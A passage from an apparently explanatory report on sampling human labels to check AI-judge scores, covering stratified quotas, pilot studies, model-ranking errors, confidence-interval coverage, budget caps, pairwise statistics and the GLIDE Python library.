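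| RTR-10 | 0.88 | 1.74 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| RTR + reranking | 1.15 | 2.62 | 1.97 | 1.22 |
| Post + reranking | 1.25 | 2.38 | 1.86 | 1.26 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.95 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Chatbot Arena average, Mistral | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.59 | 1.07 |
| Chatbot Arena average, Qwen | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Learned quotas did worst on the two reranked systems, although the main reason to run a pilot is to find hidden errors like theirs. Humans rejected 23% of the answers in the top stratum of Post + reranking, so a random pilot of five answers from that stratum would contain no rejections about a quarter of the time. When that happened, the residuals would barely vary, because almost all the judge scores there are near 1, and the stratum would get few later labels.

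The rule's handling of zero estimates probably made this worse. It switched to proportional quotas in every stratum if the estimated standard deviation in any one of them was exactly zero, but not if it was merely tiny. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores, at least one estimate was zero in every run, so the "learned" quotas were always proportional and the ratio was 1.00. Mistral's scores came from next-word probabilities, which rarely produce exact ties, and learned quotas did worse with Mistral than with Qwen on all four preference targets.

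Cai and Rafi's warning about groups with similar variation also applies to Chatbot Arena. Even ideal quotas offered little benefit there, so noise in the pilot could easily outweigh it.

On all 19 AttributedQA systems, the published ratios are lower for this score-based two-stage version than for allocating the whole budget by the judge's confidence. For Post + reranking, the ratio falls from 1.72 to 1.25. The improvement comes from dividing the first fifth of the labels proportionally, which guarantees some labels in every stratum, because the score-based quotas don't depend on the pilot outcomes. A team can therefore use a simpler procedure, setting these quotas in advance and collecting all the labels in one round.

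### Averaging the two kinds of quota

Liu and colleagues also averaged the learned and score-based quotas with equal weight. With pooling, the averaged quotas gave a lower MSE than score-based quotas alone on 17 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, with a median MSE ratio of 0.926. The exceptions were the two reranked systems. Averaging the learned quotas with proportional ones gave a lower MSE than score-based quotas on only eight systems, though these included both reranked ones.

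The average may work because the judge's confidence and the pilot are often misleading in different strata. If one gives a stratum too few labels, the other can make up part of the shortfall. Averaging doesn't help when the judge is overconfident and the pilot is too small to contain the judge's errors.

The gain also depends on pooling. With the same averaged quotas, the unbiased composite estimate had an MSE 11% to 33% higher than the pooled estimate with score-based quotas. A team that wants the lower MSE must therefore accept some bias, and ordinary confidence intervals around pooled estimates contain the true score less often than they should.

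On the preference data, the average of learned and score-based quotas had a lower MSE than score-based quotas alone in only one of eight configurations, the Chatbot Arena average with Qwen, where it was 1.4% lower. In the other seven, its MSE was 0.1% to 8.8% higher.

### When a pilot is worth its labels

A pilot can save more labels than it uses only if human labels vary much more in some strata than in others. For two equal groups, Yamin calculates that an even split has a variance 4% above the ideal when one standard deviation is 50% larger than the other, and 11% above it when one is twice the other. In the second case, even knowing the standard deviations exactly would save only about a tenth of the labels.

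The way a team reuses the pilot labels can raise this threshold. With completion and a pilot of one-fifth of the budget, better quotas have to lower the MSE by about 16% to offset the loss from the pilot. Even ideal quotas would have lowered the MSE by at most 11.1% on the preference data, so a pilot with completion could not have produced a net gain there. Composite and pooling have no such initial loss, but they still need quotas accurate enough to improve on proportional ones.

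Yamin shows that for any pilot plan, there is some population where skipping the pilot does at least as well, so a team needs some reason to expect large differences before running one. For a total of n observations, Yamin suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3), or 100 when n is 1,000. In the two-group setting, this comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case performance, but the constant matters for small budgets. With 400 labels, the formula gives a pilot of about 54, or 27 per group. At that size, Yamin's cautious rule could not change the allocation at all with the general-purpose intervals.

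A team worried mainly about confident mistakes could instead concentrate its pilot on the answers the judge is surest about. If the judge is wrong on 5% of them, 60 random labels from that group have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Spreading the 60 labels evenly over ten strata would leave only six for each.

Labels from earlier evaluations can replace much of this work without using the current budget. With a fully labeled collection, a team can replay the procedure and compare proportional, score-based and learned quotas, counting every simulated pilot label toward the budget. Liu and colleagues recommend matching the judge, labeling instructions, target and budget as closely as possible, and testing the chosen procedure on data not used to choose it. Buying a new collection just for this comparison would add to the cost.

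Old labels can mislead when the new model makes mistakes that the judge is more likely to miss. For example, labels from the other AttributedQA systems would probably not have revealed how often humans reject top-scored answers when AutoAIS also chooses the evidence. A small check of the new model's highest-scored answers is still worthwhile after such a change. For teams without relevant old labels, Liu and colleagues recommend proportional sampling within score strata, which needs no pilot.

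## Rankings, reported intervals and spending limits, 2026

An evaluation team may have to pick the best of several models or publish a score with a margin of error, and it has to stay within a budget. A design with a lower mean-squared error (MSE) can still lead the team to choose the wrong model, publish a margin that is too narrow or overspend.

### The error in a difference

The choice between two models depends on the difference between their estimated scores. If the two estimates are off by a and b, the difference is off by a − b. Averaging (a − b)² over repeated samples gives, for unbiased estimates,

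Var(difference) = Var(first) + Var(second) − 2·Cov(first, second).

The covariance is positive when the two errors tend to go in the same direction. This usually happens when humans label both models' answers to the same questions. A sample with too many easy questions makes both models look better than they are, and much of that error cancels in the difference. With separate random samples, the covariance is zero.

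For example, humans would accept both models' answers on 74% of questions, only the first model's on 10%, only the second's on 6% and neither on 10%. The models' true scores are therefore 84% and 80%. With 400 uniformly sampled labels per model and no judge, the two designs compare as follows.

| | Separate questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference, times 400 | 0.294 | 0.158 |
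| 95% margin on the difference, in points | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Chance that the worse model comes out ahead | 7% | 2% |

When both models answer the same questions, only the questions on which they differ add noise to the comparison. Separate samples would need about 740 labels per model for the same precision. Sharing questions doesn't directly reduce the labeling cost, because each model's answer still needs its own label.

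### Choosing the best of 19 systems

Liu and colleagues tested how well different designs rank the 19 AttributedQA systems. They shuffled the 1,000 questions once and used the same order for every system. For each system, they divided the questions into strata by the judge's scores, then went down the list and took labels in each stratum until its quota was full. The systems could therefore share many labeled questions, even when the same question fell in different strata for different systems.

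Allocating labels by the judge's confidence lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 systems but made identifying the best system less reliable. With 100 labels per system, this method ranked the wrong system first in 14.21% of replays, compared with 10.10% for proportional quotas. With 250 labels, the error rates were 2.79% and 0.93%, respectively. With 350, both were below 1%.

Much of this is due to the true best system, RTR + reranking, which has a human score of 71.4%, ahead of RTR-10 at 65.5% and RTR-12 at 63.3%. AutoAIS both chose and judged the evidence for this system and one other. At 250 labels, confidence-based quotas raise the standard error for RTR + reranking from about 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points, as calculated from the published figures. They slightly lower the standard errors for the next two systems, but not by enough to offset this increase.

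Sharing questions also affected error rates. The table gives them at 250 labels per system, with and without a shared question order. There are 171 pairs of systems, so an error rate of 6.68% means about 11 pairs are ranked in the wrong order.

| Quotas | Pairs in wrong order, shared | Pairs in wrong order, separate | Wrong best system, shared | Wrong best system, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
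| Proportional | 6.68% | 7.82% | 0.93% | 1.96% |
| Confidence-based | 6.83% | 7.66% | 2.79% | 3.96% |

Using the same questions across systems improved the ordering of pairs far more than either set of quotas did. With proportional quotas and separate questions for each system, matching the 6.68% error rate would take about 320 labels per system instead of 250.

Confidence-based quotas ranked pairs of systems slightly better with separate questions but slightly worse with shared ones. Liu and colleagues found that, with shared questions, these quotas raised the average variance of the difference between two systems by about 12%. Lower covariance accounted for about four-fifths of that increase. Covariance probably fell because the quotas shift each system's labels toward its own uncertain strata, so the systems have fewer labeled questions in common.

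The designs that use a pilot also ranked differently depending on the goal. All the pilot designs in the next table use pooling, the plain average of all labels in a stratum. The last column shows the average share of the true top three that appeared in the estimated top three.

| Design | Pairs in wrong order | Correct best system | Top three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional quotas, no pilot | 6.68% | 99.07% | 96.16% |
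| Confidence-based quotas | 6.41% | 98.67% | 96.08% |
| Learned quotas | 6.43% | 99.30% | 94.21% |
| Average of learned and proportional | 6.27% | 99.29% | 96.25% |
| Average of learned and confidence-based | 5.99% | 99.40% | 95.86% |

The best system ranked first more often with learned quotas than with proportional ones, although its MSE nearly doubled. Bias may partly explain why it ranked first more often. When a pilot misses the judge's mistakes in a high-scoring stratum, pooling tends to overstate the system's score. The judge makes many such mistakes on RTR + reranking, the true best system, so overstating its score would help it rank first. The same bias could lead a team to choose a weaker system if it inflated that system's score.

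All these rankings come from one leaderboard with one winner, so they can't show which design is generally best for choosing a model. They do show that a team should compare designs on the decision it has to make. The relevant measure is the error rate for first place when picking one model, or how often the best few models make the list when drawing up a shortlist.

### Why reported intervals can be too narrow

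The same replays tested nominal 95% confidence intervals with 250 labels per system. Composite is the unbiased alternative to pooling.

| Quotas | Way of combining the labels | Coverage across the 19 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based | Pooling | 93.75% to 95.08% |
| Learned | Pooling | 75.24% to 91.22% |
| Learned | Composite | 84.97% to 92.99% |
| Average of learned and proportional | Pooling | 92.17% to 94.02% |
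| Average of learned and confidence-based | Pooling | 88.09% to 93.54% |

The design in the last row of the table usually had a lower MSE than confidence-based quotas, but its coverage was worse. At the worst coverage in the table, intervals miss the true value about five times as often as their stated confidence level implies.

An interval can fail because its center or its width is wrong. Composite has no bias, and its variance estimate is right on average, so Liu and colleagues could use it to examine the width alone. They kept each point estimate but replaced the variance estimated from the sample with the true variance, calculated from all the human labels. Coverage rose to between 93.97% and 95.20%, so most of the failure came from unreliable widths.

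A variance estimate that is right on average can still be misleading when a stratum has only a few labels, as in a small pilot, because those labels often include no rejections. If humans reject 5% of a stratum's answers, 66% of samples of eight labels contain no rejections and give a variance estimate of zero. If one of the eight is a rejection, the estimate is more than twice the true variance. Most samples therefore give an interval that is too narrow.

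The AttributedQA results had the same pattern. The average variance estimate was within 1% of the true variance for every system, but the median was only 55% to 75% of it. In 27% to 46% of replays, depending on the system, the estimate was less than half the true variance. An interval based on half the true variance is 29% too narrow and, even if its center were unbiased, would contain the true score only about 83% of the time.

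Pooling with learned quotas both understates the variance and biases the estimates. When Liu and colleagues used the true variance, coverage rose from 75.24–91.22% to 86.76–95.06%. When they also subtracted the average bias from each estimate, coverage rose to 94.74–95.24%. A bias of 0.8 standard errors reduces 95% coverage to about 87%.

A team can't make either repair during a real evaluation, because both require the human labels it didn't buy. Fixing the quotas in advance removes the bias from pooling, but coverage can still be too low when strata are small. With 100 labels, fixed confidence-based quotas and no pilot, the interval for Post + reranking had only 85.53% coverage. Liu and colleagues suggest merging strata that have few labels, or giving those strata more, and then checking coverage again on an existing labeled collection.

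The number of labels per stratum also matters if the team adds a correction based on the judge's scores. On the preference data, fitting a separate correction in each of ten strata per group gave coverage between 92.42% and 93.68%. The same kind of correction without score strata gave 94.50% to 95.42%. All these figures apply to an interval computed once, at a planned sample size. Repeated checks would need a confidence sequence.

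### Hard limits and average budgets

Designs with fixed quotas use exactly the planned number of labels, but active inference meets its budget only on average. Its robust version used an average of just over 250 labels per AttributedQA system and went over 250 in about 48% of runs.

The overruns are usually small. With this budget and pool, the number of labels has a standard deviation of about 13, so about one run in 20 would exceed the budget by more than 20 labels. A team with a firm limit of 250 could aim for about 230. It would then exceed the limit in about one run in 20, but would leave some of its budget unused in most runs.

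Stopping at the spending limit lowers the chance that later items get a label. Suppose two answers each have a 1/2 chance of a human label, and the team stops after one label. The first answer still has a chance of 1/2. The second can get a label only if the first did not, so its chance falls to 1/4. If the team still gives both answers a weight of 2, it corrects, on average, only half of the judge's error on the second.

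Capped active inference goes through the items in random order and averages only over those it has reached when it stops. The random order keeps it from systematically leaving out one kind of item. In the AttributedQA replays, it used about 245 labels on average, because it never went above 250 but sometimes used fewer.

These differences can affect comparisons between methods. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores, the capped method's advantage over the stratified human mean grew from 0.9% to 4.9% when Liu and colleagues adjusted for the number of labels each run actually used.

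With fixed quotas, each stratum needs at least two labels to estimate variance, so 40 strata need at least 80. The two-round design that Liu and colleagues tested requires two labels per stratum in each round, which doubles the minimum to 160.

### Statistics based on pairs of items

Some evaluation results are averages over pairs or larger groups of items rather than over individual labels. Statisticians call these U-statistics. One example is Kendall's tau, which a team might use to check whether a judge ranks answers as humans do. Each pair of answers scores 1 if the judge and the humans put them in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders and 0 for a tie. Tau is the average score over all pairs.

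Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, extend active inference to these statistics. Their estimate averages over all pairs using predicted labels, then adds a correction from the pairs in which humans labeled both items. A pair's weight in the correction is 1/(π₁π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the two items' chances of getting a human label. If both chances are 5%, the pair's weight is 400, compared with 20 for a single item.

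Wang and colleagues control such weights by dividing the correction by the total weight of the labeled pairs, which introduces a small bias that disappears in large samples. They also mix their sampling rule with 30% uniform sampling.

The best sampling rule also changes. For a simple average, an item's chance of being labeled should increase with the expected size of its prediction error, while for a pair statistic it should increase with the expected error in the item's average contribution to its pairs. For example, Wang and colleagues measure the Gini index of income as the average gap between two people's incomes. A small error in the predicted income of someone near the median barely changes that person's average gap, because the gaps to richer and poorer people change in opposite directions. The same error for the richest person changes every gap in the same direction, so labeling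 that person's income is more useful.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets and found coverage close to the nominal 90%.

- For the Gini index, using US census data, it needed about 60% fewer labels than true incomes alone.
- For a test of whether patients' hemoglobin changed around the start of anesthesia, it needed about 20% fewer labels than measurements alone and 10% fewer than uniform sampling with the same predictions.
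- For Kendall's tau between GPT-3.5's and people's labels of the political leaning of news articles, the savings were again about 20% and 10%.

The political-leaning test is the closest to checking an AI judge. A 10% saving over uniform sampling with the same predictions means choosing the items raised efficiency by a factor of only about 1.1. The method also needs some labeled data beforehand to estimate each item's contribution, and it meets its label budget only on average.

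### The GLIDE library

A team can try many of these designs without writing its own statistical code. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) describes GLIDE, an open-source Python library from the Paris firm Emerton Data. GLIDE estimates averages and separates choosing which items to label from calculating the estimate, so a team can combine different methods for the two steps.

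GLIDE offers uniform, stratified and active sampling for choosing items, as well as the cost-based policies of Angelopoulos and colleagues. Its estimation methods include PPI++, stratified PPI++, active inference and corresponding estimates that use only human labels. It also includes Predict-Then-Debias, which builds intervals by repeatedly resampling the data. Martinon and colleagues recommend it when there are fewer than 50 human labels, or fewer than 50 in each stratum for a stratified estimate.

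A team can use the simple design that Liu and colleagues recommend by combining proportional stratified sampling with the stratified mean of human labels, but it has to supply strata based on the judge's scores. GLIDE's Neyman option needs more care because it uses the standard deviation of the judge's scores within each stratum instead of the standard deviation of the human labels. If the judge gives only a pass or a flag and each verdict has its own stratum, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of zero in both strata, so they can't help decide how to divide the labels between them.

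Martinon and colleagues tested the library on R-Judge, a collection of 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had labeled 52.5% of the conversations risky and the rest safe. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled 65.5% risky, and its labels correlated with the experts' at 0.59. The table shows results with 100 expert labels, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The strata were five areas of use, such as finance and programming.

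| Method | Width of the 90% interval, in points | Label-savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| PPI++ with uniform sampling | 13.7 | 1.43 |
| Active inference | 13.5 | 1.48 |
| Stratified PPI++ with Neyman allocation | 13.1 | 1.57 |

Correcting for the judge's errors provided most of the gain. Active inference raised the factor by about 3% compared with PPI++, and the stratified design raised it by about 10%. The comparison doesn't include a stratified mean of expert labels, so it doesn't measure how much the judge added once the conversations were grouped. The stratified design averaged 20 labels per stratum, below the library's guideline of 50, although its coverage stayed close to the nominal level.

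GLIDE uses one judge score per item and has no intervals for repeated checking. Martinon and colleagues plan to add support for several judges, early stopping and disagreement among human raters. GLIDE's *API Reference* lists functions for measuring coverage by simulation, which a team could use to test a design before buying labels.

Two documented uses of the GLIDE library replayed existing labels: the R-Judge test and the comparisons by Liu and colleagues, who used GLIDE's version of active inference. Martinon and colleagues don't report any laboratory, evaluation institute or company using GLIDE to decide which new labels to buy.
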